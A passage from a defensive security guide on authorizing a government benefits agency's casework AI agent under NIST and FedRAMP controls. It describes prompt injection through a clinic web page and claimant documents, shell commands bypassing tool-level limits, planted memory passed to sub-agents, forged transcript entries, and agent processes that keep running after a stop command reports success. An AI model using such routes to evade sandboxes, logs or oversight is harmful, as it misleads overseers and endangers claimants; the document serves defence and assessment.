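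The loss of usefulness probably depends on the task. A fixed program suits a letter about a missing report, but it works badly when the next step depends on what the page says. For example, a clinic may require patients to request reports through a particular department, and a plan written before anyone read the clinic's page may have no step for that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies the design in multi-agent systems, predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which implies that there is some loss today.

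**Tracking where data came from.** Fides, the subject of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives data labels for confidentiality and integrity and enforces rules about them while the agent runs. The integrity label concerns how far the agency can trust the source. In the classical theory behind such systems, anything made from several inputs is only as trustworthy as the worst of them:

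I(output) = min(I(input₁), …, I(inputₙ))

The benefits agency could assign an integrity level of 2 to its own instructions and records, 1 to documents from claimants, and 0 to the open web. Once the clinic's page is in the context window, everything the model writes gets a 0. If the letter tool requires at least a 1, the harness refuses the letter. Confidentiality works the other way round, so anything the model writes is as sensitive as the most sensitive input. Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet protects confidentiality when it closes off outside websites after the agent reads a case record, but guarding against the poisoned page requires the matching rule for integrity.

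The rule is easy to enforce but crude, because a single web page blocks every letter, even those it didn't influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, describes finer methods. Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call, such as the return address in a letter. NeuroTaint tracks influence through the model as well as through ordinary code. With such methods, the harness could allow a letter in which only the telephone number came from the web. But influence is harder to trace through a model than through a program, so an assessor should ask how often the method misses it.

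The survey's main lesson is that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone." For example, a filter that checks the content of outgoing letters could miss the attacker's letter, which is polite, correctly addressed and about the right case, because the only problem is where one line came from.

### Removing the web, restricting it, or suspending the power to send

Whoever draws the boundary has to choose how much of this to build. For the casework agent, there are three options, which can overlap.

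The simplest option is to remove web access. The agency deletes the fetcher from the tool catalogue, closes the network route and gives the agent an internal directory of clinics. An assessor can verify this in an afternoon. Some directory entries will be out of date, and caseworkers will have to look up unusual clinics in their own browsers, but that is a small loss for an agent that uses the web mainly to find contact details.

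Restricting the fetcher to a list of sites leaves it more useful, but the clinic's page was on the list. A list reduces the number of places where an attacker can leave a note, but it doesn't protect against a note on a listed page. On its own, it is too weak for an agent that can write to claimants.

The third option lets the agent read the web but suspends its powers to write and send while the text is present. The harness sets a marker when the fetcher returns a page, and until the task ends it refuses letters and changes to case records. Two less obvious powers have to go as well:

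- New web requests. A page could lead the model to put case data in the address of its next request, so the harness should allow no further requests unless someone fixed their addresses in advance.
- The agent's memory. If the agent can save a summary of the page, the next task may start with the attacker's text in the context window and no marker.

In the clinic example, the harness would block the letter. The caseworker would get the telephone number but would have to start a new task to write to the claimant, which is a nuisance if it happens forty times a day.

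The agency could remove most of that nuisance by giving the fetcher to a separate reader, a second agent loop with no case data, memory or other tools. The main agent passes the reader only the name of a clinic from the directory, so nothing about the claimant can leave with the request. The reader fetches a listed page and returns one field. The harness checks that the field is a telephone number and shows it to the caseworker with a link to the page. If the caseworker accepts the number, it goes into a fixed place in the standard letter. The attacker's note could then at worst suggest a false number, which the caseworker would have a chance to catch.

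This is the best arrangement for the benefits agency, because issuing letters is central to the agent's job and reading the web isn't. If the developers can't finish the reader before the official signs, the first authorization should exclude the fetcher.

None of these choices deals with the text that claimants send in. The agent has to read their documents to do its job, so the agency can't suspend letters whenever one is in the context window, but it can limit what a planted instruction achieves. If each task holds only one claimant's documents, a dishonest claimant can influence only their own case, and changes that affect a payment, the most tempting target, still require approval. If the agent reviews forty files in one context window, an instruction in one claimant's document could change what it does to the other thirty-nine. The harness should therefore give each file its own context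 window and return only fixed fields, such as "complete" or "birth certificate missing," to the agent that compiles the results.

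## Containing subprocesses and sub-agents

If each of forty old files needs its own context window, the harness has to start forty sub-agents to review them. Some will run short programs in the code sandbox. All of them may finish before anyone could add them to an inventory, so the authorizing official has to approve them in advance without knowing which ones will exist.

### Four things an agent can start

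A process is a running program. A container is a packaged program that has its own view of files and the network but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. It starts from an image, a stored template that holds the program and what it needs to run.

| What the agent starts | Example | Place in the authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Process on the same machine | A converter that turns a scanned letter into text | Component inside the boundary |
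| Short-lived container | A program that recomputes a payment | Instance of an approved type |
| Sub-agent on the agency's platform | A reviewer for one claimant's file | Instance of an approved type |
| Agent run by another organization | A hospital's agent that answers requests for medical reports | Outside connection |

Because the developers chose the converter, the agency can list it in its inventory by name and version and treat each run as ordinary use. But nobody has seen the code the model writes, and if that code runs next to the harness under the same account, it can usually open whatever the harness can open. The harness should send all such code to a container.

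The hospital's agent isn't an instance of anything the agency can approve, because the hospital decides which model the agent uses and what else it starts. CA-3 and SA-9 apply to this connection, as they do to other outside services. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* distinguishes them from AC-20, which covers access to and from the external system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizations, says not to treat another agent's output as proof of authorization. If the hospital's agent writes that a supervisor has approved a change, the harness must still verify the approval.

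The casework agent has no such connection today. But the translation company could put an agent behind its server without changing the tool's description, so the contract should require notice of that too.

### Approving a type when instances last seconds

CM-8, the inventory control, lets the agency choose the level of detail. According to NIST's discussion of the control, available in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8*, components are discrete, identifiable assets. Useful records include the owner, version and, for networked components, network address. A reviewer that lasts forty seconds has an owner and a version, but its address would no longer be useful a minute later.

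The sensible reading is that the inventory lists types and the log lists instances. CM-8 doesn't spell this out, so the security plan should state the reading and the authorizing official should agree to it. The entries for two types might look like this:

| | Payment sandbox | File reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Fingerprint of the container image | Versions of the harness, instructions and model |
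| Permissions | Ordinary user account, no credentials | Read one case record and its documents |
| Network access | None | Approved tools and the hosted model, through the harness |
| Maximum lifetime | 30 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Instances at once | 10 | 40 |
| Receives from its parent | Figures from the case | Case number and a fixed checklist |

The platform should refuse to start anything that doesn't match an entry.

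CM-7, the least functionality control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, restricts a system to the functions it needs. Its enhancements include allowing only authorized software on a list to run, and running software in confined environments with limited privileges. A program the model has just written can't be on the list. The agency can list the interpreter that runs it, but an assessor could fairly object that this approves any code the interpreter can run. Approval therefore depends entirely on the confinement.

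SC-39, process isolation, requires a separate execution domain for each running process. Open Security Architecture's *SC-39 Process Isolation* lists it in the baselines for low, moderate and high systems. In its discussion of the control, NIST accepts separate address spaces, which keep one process out of another's memory, as a way to meet it. Ordinary operating systems already provide separate address spaces, so an agency could probably meet SC-39 without a sandbox.

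Separate processes running as the same user would be weakly isolated. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in fresh containers with no route to the internet. Under all three, a process could read another process's environment variables, which often include secret keys, if both belonged to the same user. The discussion of SC-39 mentions sandboxing and virtualization, and the agency should require one of them for the payment sandbox.

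### Limits on the process, not the tool

The same experiments show why a limit inside a tool isn't enough. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the agent's working folder, even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write there because it goes directly to the operating system. When a real model did the task, it used the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. Network checks had the same gap. Two of the three products had fetch tools that checked the destination, but a shell command reached an internal server in all three.

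Li and colleagues tested particular software versions with one model and only five runs per setting. But the scripted runs used no model, so the gap comes from the software's design.

The operating system or the network has to enforce the limit instead. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test environment for coding agents that does this, using a policy derived from NIST's guidance. All traffic must go through a proxy, and a firewall rule rejects anything from the agent's user account that tries to bypass it, including traffic from child processes. The proxy allows 205 domains. The payment sandbox doesn't need access to any, so its block must also cover the name lookups that precede a connection. *Tracekit Box* (2026) recounts an incident in which OpenAI's filter missed those lookups.

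For the developers' coding agent, an assessor should check that the sandbox is on. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that Codex had substantial operating-system sandboxing but that Claude Code's was optional.

Containers have limits because they share the operating system's core. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses planted in containers. The result is weak evidence about well-configured containers, but misconfiguration is common enough to plan for. A micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system core, gives stronger separation. The agency could also run the sandboxes on a machine that holds no credentials or case files, so that an escape would expose less.

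Maximum lifetime also needs outside enforcement. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that sub-agents may also keep running after someone terminates the agent that started them. When time runs out, the platform should therefore delete the container and everything in it, and the harness should end the sub-agent's loop. An assessor can test this by checking the list of running processes rather than the agent's report.

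### Packages downloaded while the agent runs

Programs often need packages, which are bundles of other people's code. A coding agent may download a package mid-task, and that package can bring in dozens more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that these downloads expose a system to untrusted code. They also change what runs inside the boundary after the official has signed the authorization.

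Two controls apply most directly. CM-11 requires rules for software that users install, and the agency should treat an installation by a user's agent as one by the user. CM-14 forbids installing specified components without a digital signature that the agency recognizes. Where signatures aren't available, FedRAMP lets cloud providers use hashes, which are fingerprints of the exact file. A hash shows that the package is the one somebody approved, but that package could still be harmful.

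The payment sandbox can avoid the problem. Its image should contain only the few packages needed for arithmetic and dates, and the sandbox can't fetch others because it has no network connection. If a program needs another package, it fails, and a developer can propose a new image.

That would be too restrictive for the coding agent, whose work includes upgrading packages. *Tracekit Box* points out that an agent needs the network to install packages, and data can leave by the same route. The agency could run its own package store, let the coding agent connect only to that, and fix the version and hash of every package and its dependencies. Developers would wait longer for new packages, but the delay seems acceptable on machines that hold the harness's source code.

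### Authority that only shrinks

A sandbox limits what code can access on a machine. A sub-agent also acts through tools, so it needs a limit on its authority. Each delegation may pass on only authority that the parent holds and the subtask needs, and it must expire no later than the parent's authority.

Let E₀ be what the main agent may do in its task, which the harness has already limited to the caseworker's own rights. Let K₁ and K₂ be the needs of the first and second subtasks, and T the expiry time at each level. Then

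E₁ ⊆ E₀ ∩ K₁, with T₁ ≤ T₀

E₂ ⊆ E₁ ∩ K₂, with T₂ ≤ T₁

It follows that E₂ lies within E₀, so no sub-agent can do anything the caseworker couldn't. Suppose a caseworker asks at 9:00 for a review of forty files, with clerical errors corrected:

| | Main agent | File reviewer | Document reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Review forty files, correct clerical errors | Check whether case 4471 is complete | Find the date on a birth certificate |
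| May read | Forty records and their documents | Record 4471 and its documents | One document |
| May change | Clerical fields in forty records | Nothing | Nothing |
| Expires | 11:00 | 9:15 | 9:06 |
| Further levels allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the birth certificate contains a planted instruction to open another claimant's file, the reader may request that file, but the harness refuses. If the reviewer asks for a reader that can also correct the date of birth, the right to do so is outside the overlap because the reviewer doesn't have it.

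*DelegateGuard* (2026) would reject the reviewer's whole request before the reader starts. Its rule covers the purpose, kinds of data, operations, permitted data destinations and number of further levels of delegation. Rejecting the request is better than quietly removing the extra right because it leaves a record of the excessive request.

The software must also be able to determine when one grant is narrower than another. This is easy for case numbers, but a policy engine can't compare a grant limited to "clerical errors" until someone lists the fields that term covers. Ibrahim and Li found no general ordering that would settle such comparisons in every domain.

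Limits on quantity need separate treatment. If the main agent may make 200 record lookups and each of its forty reviewers inherits that limit, the reviewers could make 8,000 lookups in total. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, requires that the combined budgets of children running at the same time not exceed the parent's remaining budget. Under that rule, each reviewer could make five lookups if the main agent divided all 200 equally among them.

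Revocation must also reach every sub-agent in the delegation chain. *AgentCap* (2026) checks every link for revocation and never reuses an earlier result. If a supervisor withdrew the caseworker's rights and the harness revoked the main agent's grant, the next call from any reviewer or reader would fail. Many existing tokens offer coarser control. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), GitHub can issue tokens that cover only named repositories and expire after an hour. Such a token could stay usable for 59 minutes after a sub-agent finishes a one-minute task.

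The rule's logic is simple, but there is little experience with it. Surapani and colleagues describe narrowing at each step as a design idea that a few early sources share, not yet a settled consensus.

### Shared credentials, shared memory and writable files

The rule gives no protection if the sub-agent receives its parent's credential, because the tool then applies the parent's rights, whatever the inventory entry lists. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder if and only if its parent could. This held in all 45 runs, across three products and three permission modes, so inheritance seems to be the normal design.

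In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with a shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 when a broker, a program between agents and tools, issued a narrowed token. Both numbers follow largely from the setup, since the shared credential permitted every action by design. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose.

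Dantuluri and Sundi's review of existing software is more useful to the agency. Three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in limits on delegation, and MCP's authorization rules had only partial ones. The researchers ran only LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specification. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the benefits agency has to add the narrowing itself. This should add little delay, since each check by the researchers' broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop.

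Shared memory gets around the rule without any credential. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. They told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. A sub-agent that they then created to tell history jokes did the same, although nobody had given it that instruction. The weaknesses also appeared with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the framework is the cause. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, passed on less memory, but they did so by convention and didn't enforce a limit.

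Inherited memory can also become outdated. If someone removes a planted instruction from the main agent's memory, a sub-agent that is already running keeps its copy.

Even harmless memory can give a sub-agent information it shouldn't have. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) notes that a ceiling on permissions limits what a sub-agent can obtain from the access system, but not what it can learn from its parent. If the main agent passed its whole context to the reviewer for case 4471, the reviewer could receive details of thirty-nine other claimants without making a tool call. The harness should therefore build each sub-agent's starting text only from the fields in its inventory entry.

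A sub-agent can also influence the main agent through a writable file. The document reader isn't allowed to change records, but if it can write to a notes file that the main agent later reads, a planted instruction can reach an agent that is allowed to change them. Li and colleagues found that in all three products, text an agent saved in a memory file returned to the model's input in the next session. Deleting the file didn't remove the text completely, because the session transcript held a copy. Sub-agents should have no shared writable storage and should return only fixed fields through the harness.

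### Linking a sub-agent's action to a person's request

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may start sub-agents or follow long delegation chains "in ways that are not always visible to operators." They advise organizations to prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegations without expiry timers and recorded grant chains. They also recommend keeping a registry of agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. That comparison could reveal a sub-agent missing from the log.

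Two controls set the basic requirement. IA-2 ties each user's identity to the processes that act for that user. AU-10 demands irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed the actions the agency specifies. For cloud providers, FedRAMP specifies at least adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data, and the benefits agency could adopt the same list. For each sub-agent, the log then needs:

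- the number of the original request and the caseworker's identity;
- the sub-agent's own identifier, its parent's identifier, and its approved type and version;
- the authority it received and when that authority expired;
- every tool call, with its arguments and the harness's decision;
- the documents in its context window at the time of each call;
- when it stopped, and why.

If a claimant later asks why the agent opened a birth certificate, an investigator can follow the parent identifiers from the document reader to the file reviewer, then to the main agent and the caseworker's 9:00 request. If any identifier is missing, the investigator can't trace the action back to that request. Surapani and colleagues describe how this happens when a sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software platform but not the user.

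The agents must not be able to edit this log. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts in the most permissive mode. When the researchers put a forged entry into a transcript and resumed the session, all three products passed it to the model as a message from the user in all eight runs of each. An investigator who relied on such a transcript could blame a caseworker for a request that nobody made. The six agencies recommend isolating agents where they can't write to logs, so the harness should send each entry to a separate system as the event happens.

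Even an accurate log shows only that a caseworker's request led to an action, not that the caseworker wanted it. The agency should record human approvals as separate events, along with the exact change the person saw. Otherwise, a correction the caseworker checked and one caused by a sub-agent's mistake will look the same under the caseworker's name.

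## Selecting controls and deciding which can be inherited

The casework agent's developers have to build much of its protection, including the per-call check and the limits on sub-agents. But the model provider already secures its own data centre, and the agency's central IT office runs the login service that caseworkers use. For every control in the security plan, the agency has to decide whether the agent's team does the work, relies on someone else to do it, or shares the work.

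Many controls also contain blanks, called parameters, that the agency must fill in. For example, control AU-4 requires enough storage for audit records, but each agency decides how long it must keep them. An assessor then tests the system against the completed control.

### Common, hybrid and system-specific controls

NIST describes three ways to implement a control:

- A common control is one that another party builds, assesses and monitors, and that protects several systems. The guards at the agency's data centre protect every system in the building.
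- A system-specific control is mainly the responsibility of the system's own owner and authorizing official. The harness's rule about which documents may go into a letter is an example.
- A hybrid control has a common part and a system-specific part. NIST's example is a contingency plan, for which an organization supplies a template and each system's owner adapts it.

A control's text doesn't determine whether it is common, system-specific or hybrid. NIST considers physical protection, personnel security and incident response good candidates for common controls, and says logging, access control and boundary protection can be common too. For an agent, several of these controls can only be hybrid, because part of the safeguard depends on the agent's design.

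NIST warns agencies not to assume that an inherited control reduces a system's risks just because the identifiers match, and tells them to compare the parameters. Suppose the model provider keeps its request logs for 90 days, but claimants have a year to appeal a decision. Both security plans could list AU-11, audit record retention, yet the provider's logs would be gone for most of the appeal period.

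Control CA-6 (authorization) also requires officials to approve inheritance. A senior official authorizes common controls for other systems to inherit, and the official for the inheriting system must accept their use before the system starts operating. The official must accept the use of the model provider's controls too, even though FedRAMP has certified the service.

### The customer responsibility matrix

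NIST warns that hybrid controls can create risk when it is unclear who maintains which part. Cloud providers address this with a customer responsibility matrix, a table that lists, for each control, what the provider does and what the customer must do.

FedRAMP's older documents label each control. Continuum GRC, a compliance company, lists labels for controls the provider runs for its whole business, controls it runs for one service, mixtures, and controls the customer configures. These labels show who is responsible but may leave out the task. The benefits agency can't tell from "Configured by the customer" which setting to change. A more useful entry would read: "The provider deletes stored conversations after the period the customer sets. The customer must set the period, because the default is to keep them."

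The provider writes one matrix for all its customers, so it covers only the model service, not the harness, the twelve tools or the letters that claimants receive. The agency therefore needs its own matrix to divide everything marked "customer" among the agent's team, the central IT office and the owners of the connected systems. If the provider earned its certification through 20x, which relies mainly on measured outcomes, the agency may also have to ask the provider how responsibility for each control is divided.

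### Inherited controls and inherited permissions

"Inherit" has two meanings in writing about agents. In NIST's *control inheritance* entry, a system inherits a control when it "receives protection" from a safeguard that others maintain. Such a control limits what can go wrong. A sub-agent inherits permissions when it receives its parent's authority to act, which adds to what it can do.

A sentence such as "The agent inherits access control from the case management system" could have either meaning. It could mean that the case management system checks each of the agent's requests and refuses those the caseworker couldn't make, or that the agent logs in with the caseworker's account and can do everything the caseworker can. An assessor who reads it the first way would mark AC-3 (access enforcement) as satisfied. If the developers meant it the second way, they have described a risk that AC-3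 is supposed to limit.

The security plan should avoid the word "inherit" for permissions. It can instead include one statement that the case management system enforces the caseworker's limits on the agent, and another that the harness gives a sub-agent the right to read one case record.

### A test for inheritance

The agency can treat a control as inherited if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider implements the control. A promise, or a feature that the agency has to switch on itself, doesn't count.
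2. The provider's evidence covers this use. The assessor tested the same service, with the same features and settings, recently enough for the result to mean something.
3. Nothing the agent does may undo a condition on which the control rests.

The first two conditions would apply to any system. The third matters more for agents, because they can write files, change settings and run programs that no developer has reviewed. If D(c) stands for the things that control c depends on, and W for everything that the agent can change, directly or through its sub-agents and programs, then the third condition is

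D(c) ∩ W = ∅

The two sets do not overlap. W is the part of the reachable set that the agent can alter, so an agency that has already worked out the reachable set only needs to identify which parts of it the agent can alter.

The coding agent on the developers' laptops shows how a control can fail this condition. OpenAI requires agencies to leave its configuration file unmodified, but a coding agent with the developer's file access may be able to edit it. The provider's protections for government data would then depend on a setting that the agent can change, perhaps by following a planted instruction. The agency could store the file where the agent's account can read but not edit it. That takes the file out of W, so the condition holds again.

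If a control can't be inherited as it stands, the agency can therefore often make it inheritable by taking a power away from the agent. If the agent needs that power, the agency can split the control, maintain the part the agent can affect, and inherit the rest. If the whole control depends on what the agent is allowed to do, the agency can't inherit any of it.

### Ten controls for the casework agent

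The table applies the test to ten controls. "Others" are the model provider, the agency's central IT office and the owners of connected systems.

| Control | What others maintain | What the agent's team must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-3, physical access control | Guards, locks and visitor records at both data centres | Nothing beyond checking the evidence | Inherit whole |
| MP-6, media sanitization | Wiping or destroying old disks | Nothing beyond checking the evidence | Inherit whole |
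| IA-2, identification and authentication | Caseworkers' logins | Give each agent and sub-agent its own identity, linked to a caseworker | Split |
| AU-2, event logging | Records of requests to the model and to connected systems | Log each tool call, decision and approval | Split |
| AC-3, access enforcement | Checks inside each connected system | Check every call in the harness and pass on the caseworker's identity | Split |
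| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Separation of the provider's customers from one another | Decide which tool's output may go into which call | Split |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Firewalls and the web proxy | Set the list of sites and block the sandbox's network access | Split |
| IR-4, incident handling | Response to a breach of the provider's or IT office's systems | Recognize harmful actions by the agent, stop it and repair the damage | Split |
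| AC-6, least privilege | Nothing that decides what a casework task needs | Define and enforce the limits for each task | Keep |
| CM-7, least functionality | Nothing that decides which tools the agent needs | Approve the tools and block all others | Keep |

Only two of the ten controls can be inherited in full. The share would be higher for a full baseline, because this selection favours controls that agents complicate, but a certified model still won't provide most of the agent's security.

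Physical access control (PE-3) can clearly be inherited from the provider. The provider employs the guards, its assessor has checked the doors, and none of the agent's twelve tools can open one. This would change if the agent managed the building's electronic locks, because it could then alter something that PE-3 depends on.

Logging is split between the provider and the harness because they can record different events. The provider can record that a request arrived at 9:14 from the benefits agency's account. It can't identify the caseworker who made the request, because every request arrives under the harness's credential, and it can't record whether the harness carried out the tool call that the model requested. The harness should attach a reference number to each request it sends to the model and write the same number in its own log, so that an investigator can match the two records.

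Whether the agent can inherit any part of access enforcement from the case management system depends on how the harness logs in. Assessors tested the system's checks with accounts that each belonged to one person, so their evidence doesn't cover a shared service account. If the harness instead sends a delegated token and the system applies the caseworker's own limits, the agency can count the system's check as the inherited part of the control. The agent's team remains responsible for the harness's own check in either case.

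Responsibility for information flow is split more unevenly. The provider can keep the agency's data apart from other customers' data, and its certification should cover that. But the provider can't know that one claimant's medical report must not go into another claimant's letter, because it sees both documents only as text from the same customer.

### An incident the provider can't see

Incident handling is the control that agencies are most likely to divide incorrectly between inherited and system-specific parts, because NIST lists it among the good candidates for inheritance and many organizations already have a central response team. That team knows what to do about a stolen password. But if the casework agent sends forty claimants a false return address, someone who understands casework has to notice the error, because no system has crashed, every login is valid and the provider has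 delivered the service it sold.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the three federal agencies say they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Three of the practices would fit into the benefits agency's plan: keeping evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity, and verifying containment before the agent resumes work.

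The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or by an adversary. The attack through the clinic's web page falls outside this definition because an attacker directed the agent with a note. A plan based only on this definition would not cover the attack that the casework agent is most exposed to. The agency should write one procedure that starts from the harmful action, because at first nobody will know whether an attacker or the model's own error caused it.

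The matrix entry for IR-4 should settle several practical matters in advance:

- who can disable the harness's key to the model, and whether that person is available at night;
- how quickly the provider must tell the agency about a breach;
- how the agency asks the provider to preserve stored requests before the normal deletion date;
- who writes to the claimants.

The agency is solely responsible for limiting what the agent may do, because the provider doesn't know that the review of case 4471 needs only read access to one record.

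### The savings and the skipped checks

Inheritance is popular because it saves a great deal of repeated work. Suppose *n* systems need the same safeguard, that implementing and assessing it costs *c*, and that each inheriting system spends *r* to check that the safeguard suits it. Separate work costs *nc*, while a shared control costs *c* + *nr*, so the saving is

(*n* − 1)*c* − *nr*

If a safeguard takes ten days of work and each of 200 systems needs half a day for its check, sharing the safeguard takes the agency 110 days instead of 2,000. Skipping the checks would save only another 100 days, so nearly all the saving comes from sharing. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for most safeguards that many systems share.

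The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a shared cloud that hosts more than 200 systems, including ones for health care and compensation benefits, according to Healthcare Innovation's *OIG Recommends Improvements in Cloud Service Monitoring at VA*. NIST warns that a common control can become a single point of failure, so a fault in one of the platform's safeguards could expose many of those systems at once.

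Auditors have repeatedly found that agencies fail to check the controls they inherit from cloud providers. *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026), published by CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, reviewed 35 audit reports issued between 2014 and 2024. Twelve had findings about oversight of cloud providers, ten about continuous monitoring and thirteen about assessment and authorization, and some reports had findings in more than one category. According to the review, agencies can misunderstand shared responsibility and assume that the provider fully protects their applications and data.

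The clearest case comes from the Defense Department, whose inspector general looked at systems that used three commercial cloud services, all of which already had FedRAMP and departmental authorizations. CIGIE reports that the officials who authorized the systems hadn't reviewed all the required documents because they thought the existing authorizations were sufficient. Those documents could have revealed weaknesses in the systems. Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023) reported the auditors' warning that parts of the department might be unaware of known vulnerabilities in their systems.

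Agencies have also lost track of the controls they are responsible for. *Missing Security Controls Put the Department's Cloud-Based High Value Assets at Risk* (Meny, 2022) found that the Commerce Department had left some customer-responsibility controls out of the security plans for its most important cloud systems. The audit recommended that every plan state whether the department had implemented each of these controls or justify leaving it out. The benefits agency should adopt the same rule. Otherwise, an assessor can't tell whether a blank in the customer's column means that the control doesn't apply or that everyone forgot it.

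Evidence can be wrong even when someone reads it. CIGIE describes a 2019 audit of the Census Bureau, which had recorded security settings in its cloud as implemented when they weren't. A system that relied on such an assessment to inherit controls would have had complete documentation but less protection than the documentation described.

A provider's evidence may also be out of date. In an audit published in September 2023, VA's inspector general found deficiencies in monitoring but none in the first six steps of the Risk Management Framework, which run through authorization. OrangeSlices AI reports that VA hadn't updated its guidance on controls after NIST revised the catalogue in September 2020. The inspector general also found required documentation missing for nine of the thirteen systems selected for the audit, according to CIGIE. NIST changed the catalogue again in August 2025, adding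 one control and two enhancements, so an official should ask which release the provider's evidence follows.

More recent results are mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined eight cloud systems at four agencies in *Cybersecurity* (2026). The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the systems. Most had developed and implemented a monitoring plan, but they didn't always review the material providers sent. The service agreements for five systems met all of GAO's criteria. The agreements for the other three didn't consistently define how to measure the provider's performance or enforce the agreed level.

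These findings don't show how often inheritance fails, because CIGIE drew its lessons from reports that had already found problems, and GAO says its sample can't represent other agencies. The audits also cover cloud systems in general and don't report results for agents separately. But the mistakes they record involve reading documents and assigning tasks, and agents make both harder by adding more hybrid controls. An agency that couldn't identify who configured its cloud storage will probably also have trouble identifying who limits a sub-agent.

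### NIST's overlays for agents

NIST's overlays would eventually spare agencies part of this work. An overlay selects controls and can also set their parameters, add guidance and modify their text. NIST says organizations don't have to use these overlays and can treat them as a starting point.

The project, now called COSIS and formerly COSAiS, covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST (2026) published a plan for the reports in January:

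| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| 8605 | Overview and method |
| 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| 8605D | Single agents and multiple agents |

The report on agents comes last in the planned order. NIST first hoped to issue a draft for one of the uses early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January plan moved the first drafts, of 8605 and 8605A, to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. NIST's project page, updated on 20 October, lists only the concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline for predictive AI, with no draft of 8605D or any other report in the series. NIST plans to finish them all in 2027 if it has the resources, but it has already missed its earlier dates, so the benefits agency shouldn't plan its authorization around 8605D.

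When the report appears, the casework agent will probably need both the single-agent and multi-agent halves. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single agent as a system that decides and acts with limited human supervision, and a multi-agent system as several such agents working together. The casework agent becomes a multi-agent system whenever it starts a reviewer for a file. The generative AI overlay would also apply, since NIST intends organizations to combine overlays when they use several types of AI.

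The January outline shows how NIST builds an overlay. NIST matches the attacks in its machine learning attack taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls an organization should already have under the moderate baseline, and tailors the result to the use. NIST asked for comments on its assumption that organizations start from the moderate baseline, and may revise it. If the benefits agency rated its system high-impact, it would have to keep the stricter baseline and add the overlay's guidance.

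Some of the outline already suits agents. Its entry for AC-6 says that least privilege applies to non-human identities, including AI agents, and suggests giving each one its own identity. The outline also proposes an SC-7 enhancement, omitted from the moderate baseline, that protects against exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data). The casework agent needs that enhancement as long as it has a web fetcher. But the outline's examples are software for predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so its guidance on exfiltration is mostly about protecting the model and its training data. The agency would have to rewrite that guidance for case files.

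Other entries transfer badly. For an enhancement of SI-3, malicious code protection, the outline recommends parsing inputs for system commands, much as software detects attacks on databases. That may catch a command hidden in a data file, but it would probably miss the note on the clinic's web page, which was a polite request in ordinary English.

### What an assessor can use until then

An assessment can go ahead without an overlay. The existing catalogue applies to the casework agent, and NIST describes its Risk Management Framework as suitable for any type of system without modification. The assessor needs to know what each general requirement means for this agent, and the agency can write that down itself by following NIST's method.

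The attacks can come from the draft taxonomy that NIST released in November, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which NIST says has a new index for attacks on agents. The agency would go through that index, decide which attacks could reach its agent, and write an entry for each control that should stop them. In the outline's proposed format, with one row added, an entry might look like this:

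| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-4, information flow enforcement |
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Stage | Deployment and maintenance |
| Assumption | The harness records which sources have entered each context window |
| Tailoring | While text from the web is present, the harness refuses letters and changes to case records |
| Attack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Responsibility (added) | Split: the provider separates customers, and the agent's team enforces the rule above |

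NIST's proposed format has no field for responsibility. The agency should add one, given how often auditors have found that part missing.

The agency can compare its entries with guidance from other fields. The OCC (2026), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, with illustrative controls and risk tiers for agents. The OCC has no authority over a benefits agency, but tiers could help the agency decide which tools to test most thoroughly. The tool that changes case records would rank near the top, and the eligibility lookup much lower.

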